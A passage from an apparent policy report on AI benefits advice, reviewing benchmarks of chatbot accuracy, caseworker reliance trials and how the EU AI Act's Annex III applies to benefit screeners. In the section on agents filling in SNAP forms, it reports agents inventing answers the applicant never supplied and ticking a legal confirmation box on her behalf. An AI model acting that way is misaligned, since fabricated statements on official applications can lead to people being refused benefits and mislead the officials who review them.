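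The two studies are easier to reconcile if reading a letter and making a phone call are obstacles. The 70% of people who never called were needier than those who did, on every measure the researchers had. When people have to ask for help, those who are good at asking get it first. In the tax credit experiment, people received the simpler mailings without asking, and among families with children, the mailings helped the lowest earners most. GOV.UK Chat, which people must find in an app and opt into, probably reaches people more like the callers. Tool D, which picks people to invite, could reach people more like those who never called, but only if its developers do not train it to look for people who resemble past applicants.

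### First enquiries about credit

Lenders can also lose potential applicants before they apply. Hanson, Hawley and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Discrimination in Mortgage Lending* with a correspondence experiment, in which researchers send matched enquiries from invented people and compare the replies. They emailed American mortgage loan officers to ask about loans, using names that suggested a Black or a white customer and different credit scores. Nobody applied for a loan, so no officer could refuse one.

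On net, 1.8% of loan officers discriminated by failing to reply. A name that suggested a Black customer reduced the chance of a reply by as much as a credit score 71 points lower. Officers also sent white customers more details about loans and more follow-up messages. The experiment did not measure how many real customers give up after getting no answer or one with little detail, but those who do would have no rejection to complain about.

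The method is also useful for benefits. Officials can ask a chatbot matched questions that differ only in the language, the name or one fact about savings, and compare the answers with the law. This would reveal wrong or unequal advice without officials having to find anyone who had followed it.

### From letters and phone lines to AI tools

No experiment described here told entitled people that they probably did not qualify, and an ethics committee would be unlikely to allow it. The older evidence on the effect of such advice is therefore indirect. It comes mainly from the long worksheet, which lowered people's belief that they were eligible, and the office closures, which took away help. Neither gives a figure for how many people a wrong answer would stop from applying. The next section covers newer experiments on how far people believe AI advice.

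The people also differ. The tax authority and the state of Pennsylvania wrote to people who had not asked for anything, while chatbot users are seeking an answer, like the pensioners who called the number in their letter. About 30% called whichever number the letter gave, but either 11% or 18% of the whole group enrolled, depending on the response callers got. That suggests an advisory tool could affect its users more than an unsolicited letter affects the people who open it, whether by encouraging or discouraging applications.

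Encouraging and discouraging advice probably don't have equal effects. Someone told "you probably qualify" still has to find the form, fill it in and send the evidence, and the Californian trials show how often people stop before then, whereas someone told "you probably do not qualify" has no further steps to take. A wrong "no" could therefore stop more claims than an equally persuasive right "yes" starts, at least among people who had been planning to apply.

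## How accurate AI benefits advice is, and how far people rely on it

The harm from false negative advice depends on how often AI tools give it and how often people act on it. Several groups have tested AI models on benefits questions since early 2026, so there is some evidence about their accuracy. There is much less evidence about how far people rely on the advice, and the most detailed trial studied caseworkers, who know the rules better than most claimants.

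### Questions about British public services

Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026) built the largest test, *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, for the Open Data Institute, a London research body. It has 22,066 pairs of questions and answers on benefits, tax, immigration and 13 other areas. A language model wrote the pairs using text from 2,781 pages of GOV.UK, the British government's website, and phrased the questions like those people post on online forums. Each question has an invented asker with an age, an income and a level of education.

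The researchers put 7,355 of the questions to seven models, and a sample of 500 to four versions of ChatGPT. None of the models had a search tool. Another model then split each reply into single claims and checked which ones the GOV.UK answer supported. If the GOV.UK answer contains K facts, and the chatbot makes N claims of which S have support, the score works like this:

- Precision is S ÷ N.
- Recall is S ÷ K, with a maximum of 1.
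- The score is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

If a reply makes ten claims, eight of them supported, and includes all four facts in the official answer, its precision is 0.8 and its recall is 1, so it scores 0.89.

The models' average scores ranged from 0.75 to 0.87, but their medians ranged from 0.86 to 0.96. ChatGPT 5.2, for instance, had a median of 0.96 and an average of 0.81. The typical answer was therefore good, but a minority were bad enough to pull the average down. Users can't easily tell a good answer from a bad one, because the models almost never declined to answer. One model answered every question, and the model that declined most often did so on 1.4% of questions.

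The models' replies also contained, on average, between 5 and 17 more claims than the GOV.UK answers. Showing the models three sample answers made the replies of six models briefer, but five of those six then scored lower.

These scores are weak evidence of whether an AI judges eligibility correctly. A true statement counts as an error if the short official answer omits it. Recall counts how many claims have support, regardless of which facts they cover. A reply to the 71-year-old woman could in principle get full marks for making several correct claims about the savings limit and the claim form, even if it left out the exemption for people on Pension Credit.

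The Open Data Institute concludes that for questions like these "no advice is better than bad advice". That is right for somebody who was about to apply. But somebody who would never have applied could gain a lot from correct advice to apply, and loses little if wrongly told not to.

### Questions about American food benefits

*Public Benefits Bench* (2026), from the AI testing company Vals AI, has more recent results. The benchmark has 459 scenarios about SNAP from all 50 states and two territories. Each scenario has its own criteria, such as stating the right deadline or warning about an exception, and policy experts checked all 2,931 of them. A model's score is the share of criteria its answers meet on a random subset of 230 scenarios.

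On 12 October 2026 Claude Opus 5 led with 76.9%, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 74.9%. The best score in the original study, in June, was 68.1%. These scores belong to models that can search the web and hold a conversation, and both abilities matter:

| What the model could do | Average share of criteria met |
|---|---|
| Answer once, without searching | 28.2% |
| Answer once, with web search | 32.7% |
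| Hold a conversation, without searching | 52.7% |
| Hold a conversation, with web search | 58.4% |

Vals AI explains the gain from conversation by saying that a good adviser asks questions, as a caseworker does in an interview. That is awkward for tools like GOV.UK Chat, which discourages users from sharing the personal details that a useful follow-up question would ask for. The gain is probably overstated, though, because another AI model played the claimant, and its instructions included some of the points that the experts wanted covered. In the sample conversation that Vals AI published, the simulated claimant asks how a notice about expiring benefits will arrive. Notice is one of the criteria, and a real claimant may not know to ask about it.

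One answer in the same conversation scored low, meeting three of its five criteria (60%), but its advice was sound. The question was how long unspent benefits stay on a Missouri claimant's card after the person stops qualifying. The model explained the two methods that federal rules allow, said it could not confirm which one Missouri uses, and advised planning for the stricter one. Missouri uses the stricter one, so anyone who followed this advice would have kept their money.

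The benchmark has no separate figure for wrong verdicts, so a score of 77% does not mean that 23% of people get the wrong answer about whether they qualify. Vals AI says it would like to classify questions by how much is at stake. On the questions people ask before applying, which include most of those about eligibility, the models in the June study met 59.7% of the criteria on average, close to their overall result. The AI judge that marks the answers is a little stricter than human experts. When Vals AI compared them on 124 criteria, the judge passed 60% and the experts 66%, with the judge failing 15 that the experts had passed and passing 7 that they had failed.

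Claude Opus 5 took about half an hour per question and cost $3.95. Gemini 3.8 Flash took just over three minutes and met 65.3% of the criteria, and MiMo V2.6 Flash met 67.6% and cost $0.03. Good results are becoming cheap, but Vals AI points out that many of the best models still require paid subscriptions, which people who need food benefits are unlikely to have.

### Wrong verdicts

In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) gave models the full text of a set of rules and the facts of a case, and asked whether the person or claim qualified. They work for Aethis, a firm that sells software for deciding eligibility, so they have an interest in showing that chatbots fail. The 225 cases covered two British immigration requirements and two invented rulebooks, on spacecraft certification and construction insurance. None concerned benefits, but benefits rules have a similar structure,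 in which conditions have exceptions and those exceptions can sometimes be overridden.

In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 got 61 of the 68 spacecraft cases right, and every error was a false negative. The researchers ran each of the seven missed cases ten more times, and the model was wrong all 70 times. Asking again would not have helped anyone in these cases, and everyone with the same facts would have received the same wrong "no".

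Simpson and colleagues call one of the patterns behind these errors exemption anchoring. The model identifies that a person fails the main condition but does not properly check the other routes to qualifying. The council chatbot made this mistake with the woman who had £18,000 in savings.

By April most of these errors had gone. Claude Opus 4.6 was wrong on 1.5% of the spacecraft cases, down from 10%, although its name and version had not changed. The same kind of silent change could make a tool worse after an authority has tested and approved it.

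The British test also produced wrong verdicts. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* gives an example about Guardian's Allowance, a payment to people who bring up a child whose parents have died. OpenAI's small open model, GPT-OSS-20B, generated two false statements: that a carer could get the allowance only as the guardian of a child who had died, and that receiving other benefits for the child ruled the carer out. Either could deter an entitled family from applying.

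### Agents that fill in the form

AI agents can operate a web browser as well as answer questions. Propel, an American company whose app more than 5 million people use to check their SNAP balance, tested ChatGPT Agent and Claude Cowork on the online SNAP applications of California and Florida. It published the results on 27 April 2026 in *Can AI Agents Help People Apply for SNAP? (Part 1)*. Propel used an invented applicant, submitted no forms, and describes the test as exploratory.

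Both agents found the right website and programme when asked to "apply for food stamps", a name neither site uses. ChatGPT uploaded a bank statement. Claude could not, but it noticed that the statement's balance differed from the one in the application.

Most of the mistakes were small, but several were serious. The phone number in the instructions accidentally had an extra digit. Claude noticed the problem and ChatGPT did not, but both entered only the first ten digits, so a caseworker could not have reached the applicant. When the form asked for something the testers had not supplied, the agents usually guessed, even where the answer could affect eligibility or the amount. ChatGPT wrote that the applicant did not have her Social Security number on hand and would provide it later, while Claude wrote that she had applied for one. Both ticked a box confirming that she had read a legal statement.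 Neither finished within an hour without help.

These agents never told anyone that they did not qualify. But a guessed answer can still lead to someone being refused a benefit, and the refusal will seem to be based on the applicant's own statement. Tool C, which pre-fills forms, carries the same risk if people do not check its entries.

Propel's *How should AI agents help people manage benefits? (Part 2)* describes a precedent from before chatbots. In 2015 the software company Intuit added a feature to its tax software that submitted users' SNAP applications by fax. Some states received pages of meaningless symbols, and Intuit shut the feature down by 30 January.

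Agents could also help by immediately filing a minimal SNAP application, with the person's agreement. An application is legally valid with only a name, an address and a signature, and filing one starts the 30-day limit for a decision. This would protect the date of the claim while the person gathered the rest of the information. Both agents in the test went on to the full form, as the websites recommended.

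### What suggestions did to caseworkers' answers

Wrong answers do no harm if people spot them. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) tested whether caseworkers at non-profit groups in Los Angeles spot them. These caseworkers help people apply for SNAP and other programmes but do not decide claims.

The researchers first built a benchmark of 770 multiple-choice questions. They looked at common mistakes by state agencies in real SNAP cases, had GPT-4 write questions about them, and asked experts who had audited such cases to correct the questions and confirm the answers. One question is whether a pensioner can deduct the cost of travel to a medical appointment from her income. She can, but a younger applicant without a disability cannot.

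Between May and July 2025, 125 caseworkers each answered 45 of these questions without looking anything up. A randomly chosen 31 of them saw only the questions, and the other 94 also saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each one. The researchers chose the suggestions in advance from real chatbot output, taking the most helpful correct one and the most plausible incorrect one for each question. This let them set the accuracy of the suggestions each caseworker saw at one of ten levels, from 53% to 100%.

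| Accuracy of the chatbot's suggestions | Caseworkers' average score |
|---|---|
| No suggestions | 49% |
| 53–73% | 57% |
| 80–93% | 73% |
| 96–100% | 76% |

Even a poor chatbot helped caseworkers on average. The questions were hard, and guessing would have scored 20–25%. But caseworkers' scores levelled off once the chatbot was right more than about 80% of the time, because they did not always accept correct suggestions. Gosciak and colleagues call this the AI underreliance plateau. On the hardest questions, caseworkers with a perfect chatbot scored 65%, though copying its answers would have scored 100%.

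Caseworkers did worse with an incorrect suggestion than with none. For 35 questions, some caseworkers saw an incorrect suggestion, others a correct one and others none. The share of right answers was 38% with no suggestion, 73% with a correct one and 18.5% with an incorrect one. On the easy questions, which three-quarters of the unassisted caseworkers got right, an incorrect suggestion cut the share of right answers by about two-thirds, so many caseworkers who would have been right on their own gave wrong answers.

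Across the 35 questions, a correct suggestion added about 35 points and an incorrect one took away about 20, so the chatbot breaks even if it is right a little over a third of the time. On easy questions, a correct suggestion added only about 10 points because most people did not need it, and the chatbot has to be right more than four-fifths of the time to break even. The four-fifths figure is rough because there were only four easy questions. Still, a benefits chatbot that is right 75% of the time could improve answers to difficult questions while making answers to simple ones worse.

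Caseworkers' estimates of a chatbot's accuracy were almost unrelated to its true accuracy (a correlation of 0.04). They reported following about 70% of the suggestions, and they agreed with inaccurate chatbots about as often as with accurate ones.

The trial's design favored chatbots in some ways. The caseworkers did not have to write their own prompts, and the questions were multiple-choice, which suits chatbots. Nava's chatbot for caseworkers, which inspired the study, got 85% right on multiple-choice questions but 76% when it had to answer the same questions in its own words. The trial also measured only test answers and did not track real SNAP claims.

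Chen and colleagues also describe a 14-week pilot of Nava's chatbot in real offices. About 65% of the caseworkers with access used it, sending an average of 14 prompts each, and use declined over time. Its answers were written at a 10th to 12th grade reading level (roughly ages 15 to 18), above the recommended 8th grade level. A claimant using the chatbot alone would have no caseworker to put such answers into plainer words.

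### How far claimants rely on AI advice

Claimants probably know less than the caseworkers to begin with, so correct advice should help them at least as much. But wrong advice may harm claimants more. A caseworker who doesn't know the answer picks one of four or five options and is usually wrong even without bad advice. Claimants who don't know whether they qualify may simply apply and let officials decide, so wrongly telling them "no" stops them from making a claim that would have succeeded.

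No published trial has randomly assigned people to get AI advice about whether to apply for a benefit for the first time. Guarino's *Using AI to help SNAP recipients diagnose and restore lost benefits* describes the closest evidence, a pair of tests at Propel. Participants already received SNAP, but an expected monthly payment had not arrived, usually because of missing paperwork. One test gave about 1,300 people in California a fixed series of questions that led to the likely cause. The other, in spring 2025, gave about 1,000 people across the country an AI chatbot, with Propel's staff ready to take over when it could not help. In both tests, a randomly chosen control group did not get the tool.

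People who got either tool received their next payment sooner, and more of them had their benefits restored within the month. Guarino calls the improvements "modest but meaningful" without giving figures. The tools often advised against reapplying, because a new application restarts the 30-day wait, while submitting an overdue form or a missing signature can restore benefits faster. Advice not to apply was therefore often correct here, and it was safer than usual because people already had a case on file and could see that the money had not come.

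Among those offered the chatbot, 53% used it. People seem much less interested when nothing has just gone wrong. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) reports a hospital trial in which patients had free access to a chatbot before their appointments and used it before 17.1% of visits. Younger patients, men and people with jobs were the most likely to use it. If benefits work the same way, the people who most need a tool like B may be the least likely to use it, much as the neediest pensioners in Pennsylvania were the least likely to phone for help.

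Jo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens*, interviewed people with a range of experiences of applying for SNAP. They found that AI could ease the usual burdens of applying but added new burdens of learning, compliance and worry. Whether people felt that AI made applying easier depended on whether they trusted it to be competent, honest and well-meaning, and Jo and colleagues suspect that some of this trust was misplaced. *Large language models in the UK*, a survey report from the Oxford Internet Institute, found that between 63% and 70% of respondents at least somewhat trusted the accuracy of information from these models, depending on the topic. Public services were one of the topics.

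Experiments on AI persuasion in 2026 are about politics and donations. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), for example, a chatbot argued for or against a universal basic income. We therefore cannot tell from these experiments how many people would give up a benefits claim because a chatbot told them they did not qualify.

### Claims lost and claims gained

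Suppose, for illustration, that 100,000 people use a benefits screener and 30,000 of them are entitled to a benefit. If the screener wrongly tells 8% of the entitled people that they do not qualify, that is 2,400 people. If 70% of those people then do not apply, 1,680 people miss out on a benefit they are entitled to.

No benchmark provides the 8% figure, because the tests with the most realistic questions do not count wrong verdicts. The 70% resembles the share of suggestions that caseworkers said they followed, but agreeing with a suggestion in a test is different from giving up money. The result is proportional to both numbers, so a screener that wrongly refused 2% of entitled people would lead to 420 lost claims. It also assumes that all 2,400 people would have claimed without the screener. If only half would have, the loss is 840 claims.

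The other 27,600 entitled people learn from the screener that they qualify, and some of them claim only because of it. If 6.1% do, the added claims make up for the 1,680 lost. Letters alone raised enrolment by about 5 percentage points among the Pennsylvania pensioners, and letters with personal help raised it by 12. At 5 points the screener would add 1,380 claims, 300 fewer than were lost. At 12 points it would add 3,312, which is 1,632 more than were lost.

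A screener with an 8% error rate could therefore raise or lower take-up, depending mostly on what it does after a "yes" result. The people who lose also differ from those who gain. If the errors come from overlooked exceptions, as in the tests by Simpson and colleagues, the losses fall on people in unusual situations, such as pensioners with savings who also receive Pension Credit.

### When a true answer is bad advice

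This example is illustrative too. Suppose a benefit is worth €2,400 a year, and applying takes time and trouble that a person would value at €60. If the chance of success is p, the expected gain from applying is €2,400 × p, so applying is worthwhile whenever

p > 60 ÷ 2,400 = 2.5%.

If someone has a 20% chance of qualifying, "You probably do not qualify" is true, but applying has an expected gain of €480 for €60 of effort. If 1,000 such people follow the advice and don't apply, 800 of them save €60 each, or €48,000 in total, while the other 200 miss out on a total of €480,000. A test that counts correct verdicts would score the screener at 80%.

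The threshold rises if applying is distressing as well as time-consuming. Someone who would feel ashamed to apply, or would be badly hurt by a refusal, might value the total burden at €360, which makes the threshold 15%. For a benefit worth €100, applying is worthwhile only for people with a better than 60% chance of success, even if the burden is the original €60. Public authorities also have a reason to want a higher threshold, because processing the 800 claims that fail takes staff time and makes other claimants wait longer.

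Most tests treat a wrong "yes" and a wrong "no" as equally bad, which can make the better adviser look worse. Simpson and colleagues told Claude Opus 4.6 to check every exemption separately. Its wrong refusals on the spacecraft cases fell from seven to four, but it also wrongly approved 20 cases, and its accuracy dropped from 90% to 65%. They present this as a failure, which it would be for software that decides claims. But if each case were a person asking whether to apply for the €2,400 benefit, 23 more people would apply under the new instructions. Their applications would take effort worth €1,380 in total, and three of them would receive a total of €7,200.

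## Which steps before an application the EU AI Act covers

If a council in an EU country ran the screener that wrongly turned people away, the AI Act's high-risk duties may or may not apply. That depends on point 5(a) of Annex III and the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 on how to interpret it. The draft has no example of a benefits screener that people use to check their own chances, so readers have to infer the answer from similar cases.

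### The wording of point 5(a)

Point 5(a) of *Annex III* covers AI systems meant for use by public authorities, or by others "on behalf of" them, to evaluate whether people are eligible for "essential public assistance benefits and services", including healthcare. It also covers systems for granting, reducing, revoking or reclaiming that support.

A system's intended use is the purpose its provider gives it. The next section covers how far providers can shape that purpose, and tools that no authority runs. Public authorities run tools A to D, so these tools easily meet the condition about authorities. The European Commission interprets "public authority" using EU case law on access to environmental information. The term covers government bodies at every level, and private bodies that perform public services with special legal powers. The words "on behalf of" extend the entry to firms that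 do the work for an authority under an outsourcing arrangement.

The benefits have to be essential. Recital 58, an explanatory paragraph in the Act's preamble, lists healthcare, social security, social services, and social and housing assistance. The Commission's longer list includes housing, minimum income and old-age benefits, so an EU equivalent of Housing Benefit or Pension Credit would qualify.

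The Commission treats either evaluating eligibility or doing the other tasks in point 5(a) as enough, though a lawyer could argue that the words "as well as" require a system to do both. The Commission also includes refusing a benefit, which point 5(a) does not mention, because Recital 58 mentions it. It is therefore willing to put the purpose of the entry ahead of its literal wording, which helps the argument for including tool B.

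That leaves "evaluate the eligibility". The position of every advisory tool depends on it.

### How much weight the draft carries

The European Commission's guidelines on high-risk AI were due on 2 February 2026, before the high-risk rules were originally meant to start, according to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. The Commission published the draft on 19 May. It then moved the deadline for comments from 23 June to 23 July, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a guide by the compliance firm Secure Privacy. By early December the Commission had not published a final version, although it had promised one by the end of the year. The Commission's *Essential Services* page, its online guide to this part of Annex III, has the same benefits and credit examples as the May draft.

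Even the final version of the guidelines will not be binding. In the general principles part of its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), the European Commission accepts that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority. On the draft's publication page, it also describes its examples as incomplete and open to updating. Secure Privacy still expects the national bodies that enforce the Act to start from the guidelines, so a provider who classifies a system differently will need to document its reasons.

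### Two readings of "evaluate the eligibility"

Under paragraph 292 of the draft, evaluating eligibility is enough by itself, which supports a broad reading. The European Commission adds there that authorities often use AI solely for this purpose. Tool B, the official screener, compares a woman's facts with the conditions for Housing Benefit and produces a conclusion about her, which in ordinary language is an evaluation of her eligibility. The Commission also counts the level of a benefit as part of eligibility, so a screener that estimated how much she could get would fit the description even better.

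A narrow reading has support in paragraph 290, where the Commission describes evaluation as "evaluating and deciding on the possibility of a natural person to receive" a benefit. The authority normally does this before it decides whether to pay, but sometimes does it after a preliminary award and may then find that it has paid too much or too little. In both situations officials are dealing with somebody's case. A council could argue that its screener evaluates nothing in this sense, because the screener adds nothing to any file and officials would assess any later claim from scratch.

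Recital 58 gives some support to the council's position. It concerns people "applying for or receiving" benefits, who typically depend on them and are vulnerable in relation to the authorities. The woman was neither applying for nor receiving Housing Benefit. The summary on the Commission's *Essential Services* page is about whether authorities should grant, refuse, reduce, revoke or reclaim a benefit, which again suggests a focus on official decisions.

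Other wording in Annex III favours the broad reading of point 5(a). Point 7(c), on asylum, visas and residence permits, covers systems that help authorities with "the examination of applications" and refers to the eligibility of people "applying for a status". Point 5(a) has no similar words, although the same lawmakers wrote both points and could have limited point 5(a) to claims already made.

The narrow reading would also, oddly, leave out the errors that cost people money, because it counts an evaluation only if it is a step towards an official decision. If a screener wrongly discourages the woman and she doesn't claim, no decision follows. A decision follows only if she ignores the screener and claims anyway, and then the wrong advice has done her no harm.

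The broad reading seems better for tool B, though the word "deciding" in paragraph 290 counts against it. One answer is that the Commission, in the same paragraph, separates the decision on whether a person is eligible from the later decision on whether to grant the benefit. A screener could therefore reach a conclusion on eligibility without taking part in the grant. But "you probably do not qualify" is weaker than a decision, and a court might hold that it is only an opinion.

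### Do the draft's examples fit together?

The European Commission applies its approach to a series of imagined systems. Five of them bear on advisory tools.

| Example | High-risk under 5(a)? | The Commission's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Suggests invitations to preventive screening, such as mammograms, and checks eligibility for it | Yes | It evaluates eligibility, even though the result is an invitation |
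| Identifies people who need preventive care | No, on a condition about access | It does not determine their eligibility |
| Matches people with public support services and pre-fills applications, using anonymised data | No | Its purpose is to support delivery of the services |
| Allocates limited home-care hours among eligible people | Yes | It materially influences access to care |
| Suggests which office should assess an application | No | It does not evaluate eligibility |

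The screening example matters most for the argument over tool B. The Commission calls the screening system high-risk even though it checks who is eligible for a mammogram before anyone has applied for one. The Act can therefore cover an evaluation made before any application. A defender of the narrow reading could reply that the authority uses the screening result to decide whether to send an invitation, whereas tool B's result goes only to the woman. That difference is real, but it does not affect whether a system evaluates eligibility.

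The example about people who need preventive care is harder to make sense of. It stays out of the high-risk category only if nobody uses the output to "prioritise, exclude or otherwise influence access". The Commission lists it under proactive invitations, so the output presumably helps staff choose whom to contact. But invitations are meant to change who gets the service, as the letters in the Pennsylvania trial did. If that counts as influencing access, using the output this way would break the condition. The example makes sense only if "access" is meant formally, so that people who were not invited still have access because they can ask for the service.

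The matching example resembles tool C, but it is hard to see how such a system would work. Anonymised data cannot identify anyone, and an application for a particular person needs a name, an address and usually an income. Perhaps the developers trained the model on anonymised records, or perhaps the software matches an anonymous profile and the person adds the identifying details afterwards. The Commission does not explain. A tool that asked people to sign in and then filled in the form from their tax records would clearly be a different system.

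It is also unclear why anonymity should matter for point 5(a), since it protects privacy but doesn't improve accuracy. If the woman typed in her age, her rent and her £18,000 without giving her name, the answer would be just as wrong. The Commission may have mentioned anonymised data only to describe the system, since the reason it gives is the system's purpose.

The system in the example matches people with services "based on their needs", which is different from matching them based on eligibility. The woman needs help with her rent, so a tool that matched on needs would suggest Housing Benefit and pre-fill the form. A tool that matched on the eligibility rules would check her savings, and if it overlooked the exemption for people on Pension Credit, it would leave Housing Benefit off her list. Leaving out a benefit because someone fails a condition is an evaluation of eligibility, even if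 the tool never tells them they are ineligible. The Commission's reasoning covers only the tool that matches on needs.

If the final guidelines keep this distinction, developers will have a reason to match users to benefits by need alone. Users would then see more benefits that they cannot get, and officials would process more hopeless claims, but fewer entitled people would drop out. This is usually a good tradeoff for a large benefit with a short form, because applying is worthwhile even when the chance of success is low.

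The Commission's broad idea of eligibility, which includes how much of a service someone gets, can explain how the home-care example fits with the others even though everyone in it is already eligible. But the reason the Commission gives is influence on access, and it gives the same kind of reason for software that flags suspicious claims for investigation. Across the examples, when officials use a system on existing applications, the Commission seems to ask mostly how much the output influences the outcome. For systems that work before an application, it seems to ask whether they evaluate eligibility, and a strong influence on who applies is not enough.

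### Classifying tools A to D

| Tool | Likely result under point 5(a) | Degree of doubt |
|---|---|---|
| A: general chatbot | Not high-risk | Low, if it only explains the rules |
| B: official screener | High-risk | High |
| C: matching and pre-filling | High-risk if it checks conditions, not if it matches on needs | Moderate |
| D: model that selects whom to invite | High-risk if it estimates eligibility, probably not if it looks only for need | Moderate |

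Tool A gives everyone the same information, so it does not evaluate anyone. But if a user types in her savings and the chatbot replies that she probably does not qualify, it has done what tool B does. Whether one such reply changes tool A's classification depends on the purpose its provider intended.

The wording, the contrast with point 7(c) and the screening example all favour including tool B, while paragraph 290 and Recital 58 count against it. The Commission could remove most of this doubt by adding an example of a screener to the final guidelines. Most of it would also disappear if the council stored the screener's result and showed it to the official who later handled the claim, because the result would then form part of an official evaluation.

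The same applies to tool C when the authority connects it to other software. The European Commission treats several AI systems, including linked AI agents, as one system if their joint output materially influences a decision about an individual. If tool C pre-filled a claim and passed it directly to software that recommends whether to accept it, the combination would be high-risk even if tool C alone were not. To keep tool C out of the high-risk category, the authority would have to keep it genuinely separate from such software.

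Whether the Act covers tool D depends on how the tool picks people. A model that used tax and pension records to estimate who qualifies for Pension Credit would closely resemble the screening example. A model that looked for signs of hardship, such as rent arrears, would be more like the preventive care example, and the Act would cover it unless "access" has the formal meaning.

The Commission does not exempt systems because they help people get benefits. It treats a system that grants benefits after a positive evaluation as high-risk, partly because the evaluation may be wrong and the authority may later take the money back. Some officials will find it hard to accept that the same duties apply to tool D, which exists to reach people who are missing out. An authority that used a model to find the likeliest claimants would have to meet the full set of AI duties, while one that posted leaflets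 to every pensioner in a town would have none. The risk from tool D is different, since a household that gets no letter loses nothing it already had, but it becomes serious if the authority stops its general leaflets because the model seems to have replaced them.

### What the Act covers before a job application

Point 4(a) covers AI systems for "the recruitment or selection of natural persons". Its examples are placing targeted job advertisements, analysing and filtering applications, and evaluating candidates. The advertising happens before anybody applies, and the European Commission explains that targeting determines "who becomes aware of, and who is encouraged to apply for" a vacancy. For benefits, tool D determines who becomes aware of them, and tool B determines who is encouraged to apply.

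The Commission says recruitment begins when an employer identifies and attracts possible applicants, and it lists "pre-application screening" among the steps it includes. It cites judgments in which the EU's Court of Justice found that an employer's discriminatory statements about future employees were discrimination even though no formal recruitment was under way.

The AI Act's rules on targeted job advertisements cover only advertisements for actual vacancies, not general publicity about a firm as an employer. They also exclude advertisements placed according to a website's content, such as a nursing vacancy on a site about nursing, because everyone who visits the site can see them. Targeting may also be acceptable when it follows from an essential job requirement, such as a professional licence. Otherwise, a system is high-risk if it profiles the people it targets, meaningfully affects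 access to jobs, or creates a risk of discrimination.

An AI system that writes job descriptions can also be high-risk if it works out the required qualifications itself, rather than just turning a manager's list of tasks and qualifications into a description. The Commission notes that job descriptions may strongly influence who succeeds. Wording affects benefit claims too, since extra questions about eligibility put people off claiming the American tax credit. But point 5(a) would not cover an AI system that rewrote a council's benefit notices and made them equally discouraging, because the system would not evaluate anyone.

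Point 4(a) does not cover advice that candidates seek for themselves. The Commission's examples are a tool that improves a candidate's CV for a particular vacancy and a tool that ranks vacancies by how well they suit the candidate. It accepts that both may indirectly affect who gets the job, but excludes them because the candidate starts and manages the process, outside recruitment and the employer's control. It takes a similar view of software that suggests busy delivery areas to couriers, who can ignore the suggestion without penalty.

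Only half of that reasoning applies to tool B. The woman starts the process and can ignore the answer, but the council controls the tool and would decide her claim. An employer with a "check whether you qualify" quiz on its own recruitment page would be in the same position, and that quiz looks like pre-application screening.

The Commission classifies as high-risk a system that employment agency caseworkers use to rank candidates and suggest vacancies to jobseekers, partly because it affects which vacancies jobseekers see. Suppose the agency also runs a system that suggests support services to the same people and pre-fills the applications. Under the draft, that system could stay outside the high-risk category, although it affects which services people see. Caseworkers rely heavily on the vacancy system, and the support system uses anonymised data, but neither difference explains why affecting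 what people see matters for jobs and not for support.

### What the Act covers before a loan application

Point 5(b) covers systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or set their credit score, except systems for detecting financial fraud. It is not limited to public authorities, so it also covers banks and credit agencies. The European Commission counts a credit agency's scoring system as covered even when another firm uses the scores to make the decision.

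The Commission leaves out tools that help people prepare an application, reasoning that they support the applicant and take no part in the formal credit assessment. Such a tool may explain terms on the form and give "dynamic feedback on how specific answers may influence the likelihood of approval".

This is the draft's closest example to tool B, and it is the best argument for leaving tool B out. The phrases "evaluate the creditworthiness" and "evaluate the eligibility" are similar, so if a bank can tell a customer that her income makes approval unlikely without evaluating her creditworthiness, a council can presumably tell her that her savings make a claim unlikely to succeed without evaluating her eligibility. But the two tools may work differently. Feedback on how an answer affects the odds can be a general statement about the lender's criteria, such as that a longer repayment period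 helps, whereas a screener applies all the conditions to one person and reports the result. A bank's tool that did the same might go beyond what the Commission had in mind, and the example applies only if nobody intends the tool to be part of the credit assessment.

Lenders also have more freedom than employers to choose whom they approach. The Commission leaves out systems that sort customers for personalised marketing, as long as the sorting plays no part in assessing creditworthiness. A bank could use such a system to choose who hears about a cheap mortgage. The experiment with American loan officers showed that unequal treatment can begin with the first enquiry, before the customer applies.

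| Step before a decision | Jobs, 4(a) | Credit, 5(b) | Benefits, 5(a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing whom to tell | Usually high-risk | Not high-risk if separate from the credit assessment | High-risk if it checks eligibility |
| Telling people their chances | Not high-risk if the candidate runs the tool | Not high-risk if separate from the credit assessment | No example |
| Helping with the application | Not high-risk | Not high-risk | Not high-risk in the matching example |
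| Assessing the application | High-risk | High-risk | High-risk |

### Company grants, tax remission and subsidised loans

Some public money falls outside point 5(a). A system that assesses companies' claims for reimbursement of costs is outside because companies are not natural persons. Self-employed people are natural persons, even in their business activity, so a baker who trades under her own name counts as one, but a company owned by a baker does not. The European Commission makes this distinction less clear with an example about credit, in which a system that scores the owner of a small unincorporated business does not evaluate a natural person if it uses only business data. It is hard to see why the same data would be about the baker when she claims public money but not when she applies for credit.

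Point 5(a) does not cover tax remission, which means cancelling or reducing a tax someone owes, because the Commission does not regard it as a benefit or service as such. The Commission accepts that remission can support people financially. A family that misses a €600 tax reduction because of bad advice loses as much as one that misses a €600 payment, but only a tool that advises on the payment can fall under point 5(a). Tax credits that pay cash to people who owe little or no tax, such as the American earned income tax credit, would be hard to classify.

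Subsidised loans fall under point 5(b) when someone may assess the borrower's creditworthiness first. The Commission's examples include cheap public loans for first-time buyers or home renovation, student support schemes and small loans for people at risk of exclusion. It classes these as essential private services, although a public body provides them. Point 5(b) does not cover the feedback tool for loan applicants. If a student asked one official screener about a grant and a subsidised loan, the loan advice would therefore probably not be high-risk, while the grant advice would raise the argument over tool B. If the grant advice is high-risk, the screener is too, since a single high-risk purpose is enough.

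### Can the difference between jobs and benefits be justified?

Lawmakers created part of the difference by including advertising in point 4(a) but not outreach or advice in point 5(a). The Commission can interpret "evaluate the eligibility", but it cannot add new uses to Annex III through guidelines.

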